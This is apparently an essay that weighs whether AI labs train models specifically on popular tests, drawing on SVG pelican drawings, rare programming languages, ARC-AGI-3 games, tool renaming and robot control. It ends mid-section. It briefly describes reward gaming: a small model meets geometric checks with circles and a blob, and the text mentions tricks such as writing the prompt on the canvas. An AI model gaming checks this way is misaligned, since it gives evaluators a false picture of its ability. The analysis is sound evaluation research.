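The judge is another weak point. Castillo used only one and did little to check its ratings against human opinion. In the *Pelican SVG Environment* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, two vision models scored the same drawing 0.64 and 0.88 out of 1. When the developers asked a judge whether a picture showed a pelican riding a bicycle, it answered yes, but when they asked it to describe the same picture without a hint, it called it a cartoon duck. A bias towards one lab's style would do little harm in Castillo's analysis, because it would raise scores across that lab's whole grid, but a judge that can't tell a good pelican from a poor one would hide a real boost.

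In a post also called *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) acknowledged that until then he had only spot-checked other animals at random. Castillo's experiment cost about $80.

A larger budget would not remove the main limitation, which Castillo acknowledges. If a lab trained its model on SVG drawing in general, or just on animals riding vehicles, all 48 pairs would improve at once. This would raise *L*, the lab's general level in the regression, but so would a better model, so the regression can't distinguish the two. Castillo thinks general SVG training is the more plausible explanation, and says that Google does it openly.

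### How a lab could train a model to draw

Researchers can apply RL to drawing, even though there is no single correct answer to check, by turning the model's code into a picture and scoring the picture.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, gave models an image and trained them to write SVG code that reproduces it. The model made 64 attempts at each image. The training program rendered every attempt, compared it with the original and used GRPO to strengthen the better ones. One part of the reward was

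*R* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)², limited to between −1 and 1.

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the values at point *i* in the two images, after each image is rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and *N* is the number of points. A perfect copy scores 1. For two unrelated images the average squared difference is about 2, so an unrelated drawing scores about −1. Other parts of the reward compared outlines and content, and discouraged needlessly long code.

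Before RL, the researchers trained the models on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images, this training reduced the error on difficult test images from 23.1 to 8.6, and RL then reduced it to 4.0. Without this training, RL reduced the error only to 14.2. The original model wrote SVG so badly that it rarely produced an attempt worth reinforcing.

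They then tested the models on three collections kept out of training. RL lowered the 7B model's error on emoji from 6.4 to 4.9 and on fonts from 7.1 to 4.7. On icons, the pictures scored closer to the originals on measures meant to reflect human perception, but the point-by-point error rose slightly. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the error rose because icons consist of thin black lines, where a small shift changes many points.

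The collections were new to the models' SVG training, but the task and format were the same, and the training files were mostly simple icons and logos. This is transfer within a family, the kind that would raise every pair in Castillo's grid.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the pelican case. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by RL on about 16,000 captions, without any example drawings. A vision model scored how well each rendered picture matched its caption. Although Qwen3-8B handles only text, it learned to draw recognisable scenes from written requests. It still did worse than OmniSVG, a model trained on captions paired with SVG files, and a smaller Qwen model did not benefit from the training. The RL took four days on eight graphics processors, which is very little computing for a leading lab.

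Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a similar reward. Code that failed to render received no reward, and working code received more the better its picture matched the request. On a test of combining objects, such as a handbag to the left of a wine glass, the model's score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100, surpassing DeepSeek-R1, a far larger and generally more capable open model. During training, Qwen also began to build objects from simpler parts and to add related details that nobody had requested.

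Before that training, skill at SVG had tracked general ability fairly well. Chen and colleagues found that the models' ranking largely matched their reputation for coding, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the top. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 drew best from text, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned it specifically for SVG. Neither team could examine the model's training, so its high ranking could come from either generalisation or similar training, as could a high *L* in Castillo's grid.

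An observer could look for models that draw much better than their coding ability predicts, as the trained Qwen model did. This has become harder as the drawings have improved. In July 2026 Willison wrote, as quoted by Hugging Face, that the link between a model's pelican drawings and its quality had been "mostly severed". SVG training at some labs could explain this, but so could the test becoming too easy. Hugging Face collected 139 drawings of pelicans on bicycles from seven leading models, and 136 passed every geometric check.

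### Training on a single picture

Hugging Face's environment also makes narrow practice very easy. Anyone can use this public program to train a model on its 30 tasks, which cover six animals on each of five vehicles. An initial check rejects invalid files and tricks such as writing "a pelican riding a bicycle" on the canvas. The picture then gets a geometric score based on features such as two level wheels of similar size, something joining them, and a rider on top. Finally, a vision model judges whether the picture shows the right animal and vehicle.

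The developers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, only on the famous pair. In two runs that rewarded only the geometry, the geometric score rose from an average of about 0.37 to 0.62 in one and 0.64 in the other, but the vision model's score stayed close to zero. Qwen had learned to write valid files and arrange shapes like a bicycle, but not to draw a bird. Two equal circles, a bar between them and any blob above earn a perfect geometric score.

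Including the vision model in the reward didn't help, because it scored nearly every attempt zero and left GRPO with nothing to learn from. So practising the exact picture did not produce a good pelican in a model that could barely draw. A strong model already produces drawings good enough for RL to refine, so such practice is more likely to work and harder to detect.

Training on a single subject can work well for a larger model. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how Narreddi and two collaborators trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to paint flowers in JavaScript. The model writes a program for p5.brush, a library that imitates paint bleeding into paper. A browser runs the program, and a judge model compares the painting with others that Narreddi rated by hand.

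Narreddi's first reward combined nine signals, including marks out of ten for recognisability, technique and depth. The reward rose to about 0.65 and stopped, and every attempt was the same flat flower with five round petals. Five of the signals measured almost the same thing. He replaced the marks with a judgement of which of two paintings was the better watercolour, and gave it 60% of the weight. The next run reached the earlier maximum three times faster and went past it. His project shows that a lab can train a model to draw even when quality is a matter of taste.

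In Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), an engineer repeats the project with public code. In the run closest to Narreddi's recipe, the average reward rose from 0.45 in the first third of training to 0.72 in the last. Most of the early gain came from eliminating nearly blank or shapeless paintings. All the training used one subject, a peach hibiscus, and the paintings within each run came to look like versions of the same flower. According to its description, the trained model, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, does not generalise to other drawing tasks, but the description gives scores only for the hibiscus.

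The variety of the requests probably matters a lot. A model trained on 16,000 different captions learned to illustrate new ones, while one trained on a single flower learned mostly to draw that flower. If a lab had trained this way on the pelican alone, its advantage would probably have been mostly in one part of Castillo's grid, where he was most likely to notice it.

The engineer also notes that leading models can already paint watercolours in JavaScript from a prompt. Willison got Claude Fable 5 to paint a pelican on a bicycle this way with a single sentence. Models have very little human work in p5.brush to learn from, but plenty of general web-graphics code. A leading model may therefore be able to paint a good watercolour without any practice with watercolours.

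### Coloured pencils

SVG is too familiar a format to show how a model copes with a new drawing tool. For *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026), the company TryAI used a tool set made for the test. The model chooses a pencil's colour, width and pressure, draws strokes and dots, smudges and erases. There are no solid fills, so it has to build up tone in layers. It can also look at the canvas at any time and make corrections, which the usual SVG test doesn't allow.

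Four models each made seven drawings: copies of the *Mona Lisa* and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and five pictures from written prompts. A program scored how closely the structure of each copy matched the original, and TryAI judged the rest by eye. TryAI sells access to AI models, so it benefits from the attention such comparisons attract, and it says these are not objective tests of capability.

IBM Think's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol drew best and cost least. Claude Fable 5 came second and cost $160.58 for its seven drawings, about 20 times as much as any other model. Grok 4.5 made 1,349 tool calls, about two-thirds of them to adjust settings, and TryAI called its finished drawings "basically garbage". TryAI also tried some open models, and several returned a blank canvas.

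TryAI made the tools for this test, so GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to have practised with these exact tools. It is more likely to have practised drawing the subjects, since both paintings are among the most reproduced in the world. The tools also resemble other drawing software, where colour, line width and opacity are standard settings. The model may have learned to draw with a range of such programs, or it may have relied on general ability. TryAI has since published the tools' code, so the same test will be less informative for later models.

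All eight scored copies finished with a lower score than they had reached earlier. That alone is weak evidence against the models, because a model that looked at its canvas 22 times, with scores that only fluctuated at random, would finish on its best score in just one run out of 22. Two of the runs provide stronger evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached its best *Mona Lisa* at about the fifth look and made it worse over the next 17, while Fable 5 looked 27 times and hardly improved after the fifth.

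Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with SVG in *Render-in-the-Loop*. When they showed Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 the unfinished picture after each step, the drawings improved very little or got worse. They then trained a model on about 850,000 drawings split into steps, with an image of the canvas after each step. That model learned to use the canvas and beat strong open models of a similar size.

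If a developer had given its model a lot of practice at drawing while watching the canvas, the later corrections should have helped. The coloured-pencil results are therefore modest evidence that these models had little effective practice of that kind, but they don't show much about practice in writing a whole drawing at once. Written criticism may be easier for a model to use, since models in the watercolour project generally improved their paintings over three rounds of comments from a vision model.

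### A test that would separate the explanations

Castillo's grid varies the animal and the vehicle but keeps the format fixed. To separate the effect of SVG training from general ability, an experimenter could also have the same models draw the same pairs in a new format, such as a pen language with its own commands and rules, invented after the models' release and explained in the prompt. The models should also do a spatial task that involves no drawing, such as placing furniture in a room to meet a written list of requirements. A program can check the layout against the list.

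What matters is how far one model's lead over the others carries across these tasks. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Source of the lead | Famous pair in SVG | Other pairs in SVG | Same pairs in the new language | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the famous pair | lead | little or none | little or none | none |
| Practice with SVG in general | lead | lead | small lead | little or none |
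| Practice with many drawing programs | lead | lead | lead | small lead |
| General ability | lead | lead | lead | lead |

Suppose a judge prefers model A's drawing to model B's in 70% of SVG comparisons but only 52% of comparisons in the new language. Most of A's lead is then specific to SVG. If A wins 70% and 68% instead, SVG practice explains very little of the lead. Comparing drawings side by side also avoids the problem of several strong models all getting nearly full marks. The experimenter should count invalid programs separately, because a model that keeps misspelling the new commands may still be able to place the pedals correctly.

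The experiment needs more drawings than Castillo's. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting his 0.6-point margin to 0.2 would take nine times as many drawings, or 27 of each pair by each model. At his prices, that would cost about $720 for SVG alone. At least two judges should describe each picture without being told what it is meant to show, and then rate it.

A lead only in SVG would not show which stage of training produced it. The developer might have used RL with rendered pictures, or included more SVG files in pretraining.

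The hardest case is a lab that has trained its model to use dozens of drawing programs, including invented ones. The model would do well in the new language, and only the furniture task would distinguish it from a generally able model. If the lab had also trained it on spatial puzzles, even the furniture task would not distinguish the two.

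## Tests with altered tools, rare languages and new games

Asking models to draw in a newly invented pen language would change the tool but keep the task the same. Researchers have run many tests of this general kind on finished models. Some only rename the tools, some use programming languages that few people write, and some use games designed for the test. Changing more of the tool makes a success more informative but a failure harder to interpret, because the new tool may be difficult in itself or may suit the model badly.

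### The same tool under another name

Small models sometimes call a plausible-sounding tool that doesn't exist instead of one on their list. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models were using names from their pretraining data, so the researchers renamed the tools to suit the model.

Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a tool's description and has it propose a name 32 times. For each proposal, a program counts how many of the others have nearly the same spelling. Two names are close enough if turning one into the other takes at most *τ* single-character changes, where

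*τ* = 0.2 × (length of the longest proposal).

If the longest proposal has 15 characters, the limit is three changes. The proposal with the most near-copies becomes the tool's new name. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on lists of tools, the models' proposals became more alike, which supports using similarity as a sign of familiarity.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B on MetaTool, a test of choosing among 199 tools.

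| Tool names | Similar tools | Tools for a given user | No suitable tool | Several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 73.9% | 53.5% | 78.7% |
| Chosen by two software engineers | 69.3% | 78.9% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
| Chosen by PA-Tool | 70.4% | 79.9% | 66.0% | 88.3% |

Among the four small models, the largest gain was 17 points, by Llama3.2-3B on cases where it had to recognise that no tool was suitable. On RoTBench, another test of tool use, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing a tool rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, which means it chose correctly in 11 more of the 105 cases. Larger models usually gained less.

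Familiarity may explain less of the benefit of PA-Tool's renaming than Lee and colleagues suggest, because names chosen by people helped nearly as much. Some of the original names were obscure. For example, PA-Tool renamed "Figlet", which turns text into lettering made of typed characters, to "ascii_converter". Three people who compared the names without knowing their origin preferred PA-Tool's in about half of their judgements and the originals in about a tenth. A model can fail with an obscure name because the name doesn't show what the tool does, even if the model never memorised a better one.

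Newer models seem less sensitive to names. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues in which it had to make the right tool call. Renaming and reordering the details a call must include lowered its accuracy from 76.7% to 76.0%, a difference of two dialogues. Adding outdated examples and making other changes to the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding one extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes combined.

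They also made heavier changes to a separate set of 200 tool calls. Qwen failed 45 calls that it had made correctly before the changes, all of them invalid or incomplete in ways that a simple program could detect. Given an exact description of each error and asked for a correction, Qwen fixed 33. Retrying without that description helped very little. Qwen could therefore do most of these tasks, and a test that counted only first attempts would have underestimated its ability with the altered tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points under the same changes.

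One of RoTBench's noisier levels shuffles the tools' names in half of its cases, attaching each name to another tool's description, so a model that chooses by name can easily choose wrongly. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) replaced all the names with neutral identifiers based on each tool's position in the list. The spread between scores on the normal and corrupted lists narrowed for every model, in several cases by more than half. The models had apparently relied on the names and could use the descriptions when the names meant nothing. But the spread would also narrow if the score on the normal list fell, so a narrow spread alone doesn't show skill.

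Changing what a tool returns may be a more useful test than changing its name or description. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, compared four kinds of change across seven models and 15,456 test cases. Altering the tool's output, for instance by leaving out evidence or adding a misleading candidate, hurt performance most. A model can therefore pass a renaming test and still have trouble when the same tool returns an unusual result.

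A model that had practised extensively with one drawing program could probably cope if the command "forward" were renamed "P". Passing a renaming test is therefore evidence only against the narrowest kind of training, in which a model has learned exact strings of text. A failure is weak evidence of narrow training, but only if the new name is as clear as the old one.

### Rare programming languages

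An unusual programming language changes much more than the names. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gives models 80 ordinary programming problems to solve in five languages invented mostly for amusement. Brainfuck programs are written with eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

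The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes all six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript, so the problems were not too hard for them. The best score in any of the rare languages was 11.2%, and every problem solved in those languages came from the easiest quarter.

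The models had each language's documentation in their input. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped a little more than the examples did. The 11.2% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback. The *EsoLang-Bench* website also reports early results for coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them write files and run programs. OpenAI's Codex had the best of these results, 13.8% in Brainfuck.

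Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models were poor at applying their problem-solving ability to languages outside their training. They pointed to the small amount of public code in these languages. GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. They also argued that these languages have almost no commercial value, so labs have little reason to pay to train models on them.

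Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session. It could run code any number of times, keep its files between problems and make up to three submissions per problem. Each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

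| Language | GPT-5.4, documentation only | GPT-5.4, five rounds of feedback | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, documentation only | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

New training can't explain GPT-5.4's rise unless OpenAI changed the model without renaming it. The score rose because of what the harness allowed the model to do. GPT-5.4's training had also ended before the benchmark was published, so its training data could not have included a copy of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 failed only one of the 320 problems, which leaves almost no room to measure stronger models. The averages for the other agents were 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and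 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, a technique known as metaprogramming. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Python let it name memory cells and reuse working pieces, whereas someone writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of every position.

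When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Letting GPT-5.4 use JavaScript or Rust instead of Python made almost no difference, so the advantage came from access to a familiar language.

The researchers then tried to pass this strategy on to weaker agents. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

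| Agent | No help | Written advice | Helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The helper code contained general routines, such as those for arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions. Sonnet could solve most of the problems once it had these routines, so it had originally failed largely because it didn't build them itself. A low score in a rare language can therefore reflect a lack of suitable tools as much as an inability to learn the language.

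Scarcity of public code was also a poor guide to difficulty. Brainfuck has by far the most public code of the four languages, yet Sonnet solved only 15% of its problems, compared with 70% in Shakespeare and 100% in Whitespace. In the first study, every model had scored zero in Whitespace. Most of those attempts were not valid programs, often because they contained visible characters. But as an agent, even Haiku solved 81% of the Whitespace problems. The models seem to have had trouble writing invisible characters directly and to have done much better once they could use other software to produce and check them.

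GPT-5.4's success is good evidence against narrow training in Brainfuck, because a model with a lot of such practice should not have needed Python so much. It is weaker evidence against family training, because coding environments teach models to write a program, run it, read the error and try again, and labs have bought many such environments. The agents may have carried those habits into new languages. That would still be transfer to a considerably different task, since nobody writes ordinary software by generating Brainfuck.

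The test also separated models that score similarly on familiar work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in well-known Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.6%. In the rare languages, Kimi averaged 11.3% and Opus averaged 86.9%. Kimi may have learned a narrower skill, or it may be worse at long sessions of any kind. Kimi also ran in a different harness, but this is a less likely reason, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when Sharma and colleagues moved them into that harness for two of the languages.

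### Games with unexplained rules

Unlike the rare languages, which are documented, the puzzle games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* require the model to discover the rules by acting. Each game is shown as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the model can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It receives a prompt to play the game and win, with no explanation of what winning means. The model might press a key, find that a block moved, try the block against a wall and gradually work out that the block has to reach a gap. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

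The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. Apart from easy opening levels, each level had to be hard enough that random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The score measures how efficiently the model plays. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

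*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes one-fifteenth of the score. A model that completed only the first level of every game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.7%.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 99.1% by November.

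These scores come from different set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also uses the developer's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, quoted ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and gave Claude Fable 5.2's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

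| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Highest score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up, but its highest score with any harness is lower than Astra's, so even the ranking depends on the harness.

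#### How much the harness explains

The standard score rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra without the adapted harness. The harness accounts for most of the remaining distance to 100%. The headline in The Next Web, a technology news site, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the amount of reasoning mattered a lot in the standard set-up but very little in the adapted one.

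| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many of the failures under the standard set-up therefore seem to have happened because the model lost track of its earlier work. Preserving hidden reasoning gives the model no information about a particular game, so this gain differs from Opus 4.6's gain with a hand-made harness, which helped on a known game but not on an unfamiliar one. The adapted set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score across the whole private set.

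A harness can still be tailored to the format without being tailored to particular games. In June 2026, an entry from the company Tufa Labs, using a small open model, won the first milestone prize in the foundation's competition (ARC Prize, 2026). The entry turns each game into a coding problem, which the model tries to solve by writing and running Python. Its designers supplied that idea, whereas the coding agents working in Brainfuck came up with generators themselves.

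Testing GPT-5.4 with its reasoning preserved would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. If it still scored close to zero, most of the rise since March would be due to the newer models. The outcome is uncertain, because GPT-5.4's score in the rare languages jumped from single figures to 99.7%.

#### Whether the developers trained for it

The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private ones to test commercial models and reserves the rest for its competition. It deliberately made the public games easier than the private ones and different from them. A program that replays human moves scores 100% on the public games, so the official leaderboard excludes scores from those games.

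Private games make narrow training unlikely. But testing a commercial model requires sending the games to its developer's computers, and the foundation acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. Switching to the 55 reserved games would carry the same risk.

Training on similar games is much harder to rule out. The foundation counts practice on many artificial lookalike games as a form of overfitting, and aims to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can enforce this for the harness because it runs the tests, but it has no comparable control over training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open whether the model practised on grid games.

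Developers also had time to prepare, because a preview made the format known well before the official launch. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes this preview, which had three public and three private games. A lab with good coding models could easily write more games like these and use them for reinforcement learning, since each game is a small deterministic program that can compute its own score.

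A smaller model's low score is weak evidence that Anthropic did not train all its models on lookalike games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, shortly after Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 72.4%. If Anthropic had given all its models effective practice with such games, Haiku should probably have scored higher, since even models with 7 billion weights improved greatly in the text environments they practised in. But Anthropic may have trained only its larger models this way, or Haiku may have been too weak to benefit.

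Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have been public since 2025, sometimes rose long before scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Practice on similar puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty, because the puzzles provide worked examples while the games require exploration over many moves.

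In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This efficiency is surprising whether it comes from generalisation or from similar training, and ARC Prize had expected exploration to remain a human advantage. A player who needs few experiments must already have good guesses about what a moving block or a coloured bar might do. Practice with similar games would supply those guesses, but general knowledge of games and careful thought before each move might too.

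ARC Prize found that the model kept notes in a compact notation, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its planned next steps. The notes are good evidence that the model worked out the rules of each game during play instead of recalling a solution, but they don't show where it learned to take such notes. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

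A high score on the private games is therefore strong evidence against memorised solutions, but only modest evidence against practice with the same kind of game. The failures in March are less informative than they seemed. GPT-5.4's score of 0.2% suggested that it had not been trained effectively on similar games, but poor exploration, a harness that didn't keep earlier information, or a scoring rule that gives little credit for slow solutions could also explain it.

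The foundation could separate the remaining explanations by writing games with a different format. The player might control a machine by typing sentences, or have to learn the rules from sounds described in text. A model with practice in grid games should lose much of its advantage, while a model that is good at discovering rules should keep most of it. The foundation would also need to test the new format on people to check whether it is harder.

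### A humanoid robot as a tool

Robots differ more from a language model's usual tools than programming languages or puzzle games do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

How to interpret a robot test depends mainly on how the model was connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. The same models can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, separate software that has already learned to move the body. The team concluded that current models could not control humanoids without such a controller.

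If GPT-6.2 Astra had such a controller, the 61% measures its ability to choose sensible instructions. A command like "walk to the table" is an ordinary tool call, which models have practised extensively. The controller would handle balance and footwork, much as the helper code handled the arithmetic in Brainfuck. If the model had set the joint angles itself, the same result would be far more surprising, and would make it more likely that the model had practised with simulated robots.

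Little is known about such practice. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier GPT-6 Astra highlights computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It doesn't list robotics, but a list of selling points is weak evidence about training. A lab could build practice environments without buying robots, because free robot simulators are widely available and a program can easily check whether a robot has reached a table.

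The total score also doesn't show which tasks the model can do. A score of 61% on 100 independent episodes would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but these episodes cover only ten tasks. A model that always succeeded at six tasks and nearly always failed at the other four would get about the same total as one that succeeded 61% of the time at each task. The first pattern would suggest that the model has some specific skills and lacks others, and the second that it has a general but unreliable skill.

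Failures are harder to interpret with robots because language models think slowly. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* names the delay between commands as one of their main limitations. A simulator can pause until the next command, but a real robot that is losing its balance can't. A model might know the right correction and still fail because it sends it too late.

An experimenter could learn more by testing the same models on the same tasks, but replacing the humanoid with a simulated crane and then a six-legged machine. The prompt would explain the commands, and each machine would need a controller of similar quality. If one model kept its lead with all three bodies, that would count against special practice with humanoids, though the model could still have practised on many kinds of robot.

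### How public tests age

A test of unfamiliar tools is most informative when it first appears, because labs can later use its published examples, graders and descriptions to build similar training environments. For example, *EsoLang-Bench*'s problems, test cases and interpreters are public, so a lab could start training on them within days. Labs may have little commercial reason to do this at first, but a low score that attracts attention may make them want to raise it.

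Keeping a test set private protects against training on the test items themselves for much longer than it protects against training on similar items, because a developer who knows the format can generate lookalikes, as with the earlier ARC puzzles.

Bayes' rule shows that the same score can support opposite conclusions depending on when the test is run. Suppose, leaving narrow training aside, that a model would master a set of private games with probability 0.9 if it had practised with similar games, and 0.3 if it hadn't. Just after the games' format becomes public, an observer might give a 10% chance that the model had such practice, and a success would raise this to 25%. Some months later, the observer might start from 60%, and the same success would raise it to 82%. These numbers are only illustrative.

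The safest comparison uses models whose training ended before the test was published. GPT-5.4's results in the rare languages meet this condition, so they are unusually good evidence against practice on the benchmark itself. The high scores on *ARC-AGI-3* don't meet it, because they come from models released at least three months after the benchmark's launch. Those models may have trained on lookalike games, but their scores could also reflect ordinary progress, since the newer models are better at almost everything.

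Older models can provide a partial check on this. If a developer still offers GPT-5.4, an experimenter could run it and a newer model on a newly written test, in the same harness, and compare the newer model's lead with its lead on an established test of similar difficulty. A much larger lead on the established test would suggest that special preparation had contributed to it. The new test has to differ in format as well as content, or the comparison will not detect practice with the whole family of tests.

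## Traces that training leaves in a released model

Training with a tool can change a model's habits as well as its success rate. The model may favour one way of writing a call, do worse outside a familiar harness, use a detail about the tool that it wasn't given, or write nearly the same solution every time. Outsiders can look for these habits without seeing the training data, but most of the habits have other possible causes.

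### Tools that developers say they trained on

Developers sometimes disclose that they trained a model on particular tools. Anthropic publishes definitions of tools for running shell commands, editing files, keeping notes, and controlling a desktop or a browser. The customer's software carries out the calls, so a customer could define an equivalent tool instead. Anthropic recommends its own definitions because it optimised Claude on "thousands of successful trajectories that use these exact tool signatures". A signature is the tool's name and the details that a call must include.

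The company's description of its own training is strong evidence of narrow training on those tools. That training also matters for programs Claude has never used, because the shell tool can run almost any program that accepts typed commands. If Claude operates the drawing program through the shell, it is using a heavily practised method even if the program is new.

In 2025 Anthropic also matched versions of its text editor tool to generations of models. The version for Claude 4 models lacked the undo_edit command. We would expect this matching if Anthropic had trained each generation with its own version, but companies also tie software versions to products for reasons unrelated to training. If a Claude 4 model tried to call undo_edit when its instructions didn't mention the command, that would show that its training had included information about another version, possibly only from the public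 documentation.

OpenAI's apply_patch tool is for editing code. The model lists the lines to add, delete or replace in a format called V4A, and the customer's software makes the changes. Customers normally have to describe the format of a tool's calls, but OpenAI tells them not to for apply_patch because the model can already write them. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The V4A Diff Format* that OpenAI specifically trained its models to produce V4A. That is plausible, but Vaughan is an outsider, and OpenAI's servers could also be adding a description of the format where customers can't see it. In its advice on GPT-5.1, OpenAI urged makers of coding agents to switch to its new, named version of apply_patch. It may have done so because the model was trained on that name, or because the new version is better built.

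Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* describes a second version of the model for customers who combine their own tools with bash, a standard program for typed commands. Google's cloud documentation describes this version as better at prioritising custom tools such as view_file, so the ordinary version probably used bash too often when a custom tool was available. Extensive practice with bash could produce that habit, but so could the many bash commands on the web. Bash may also be the sensible choice, because it can already display and search files.

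A tester could check this by offering a custom tool that is clearly better for the task, such as one that displays a file in seconds when the equivalent bash commands take minutes. If the model still chose bash, good design would not explain the preference, though pretraining still might.

### Scores that depend on the harness

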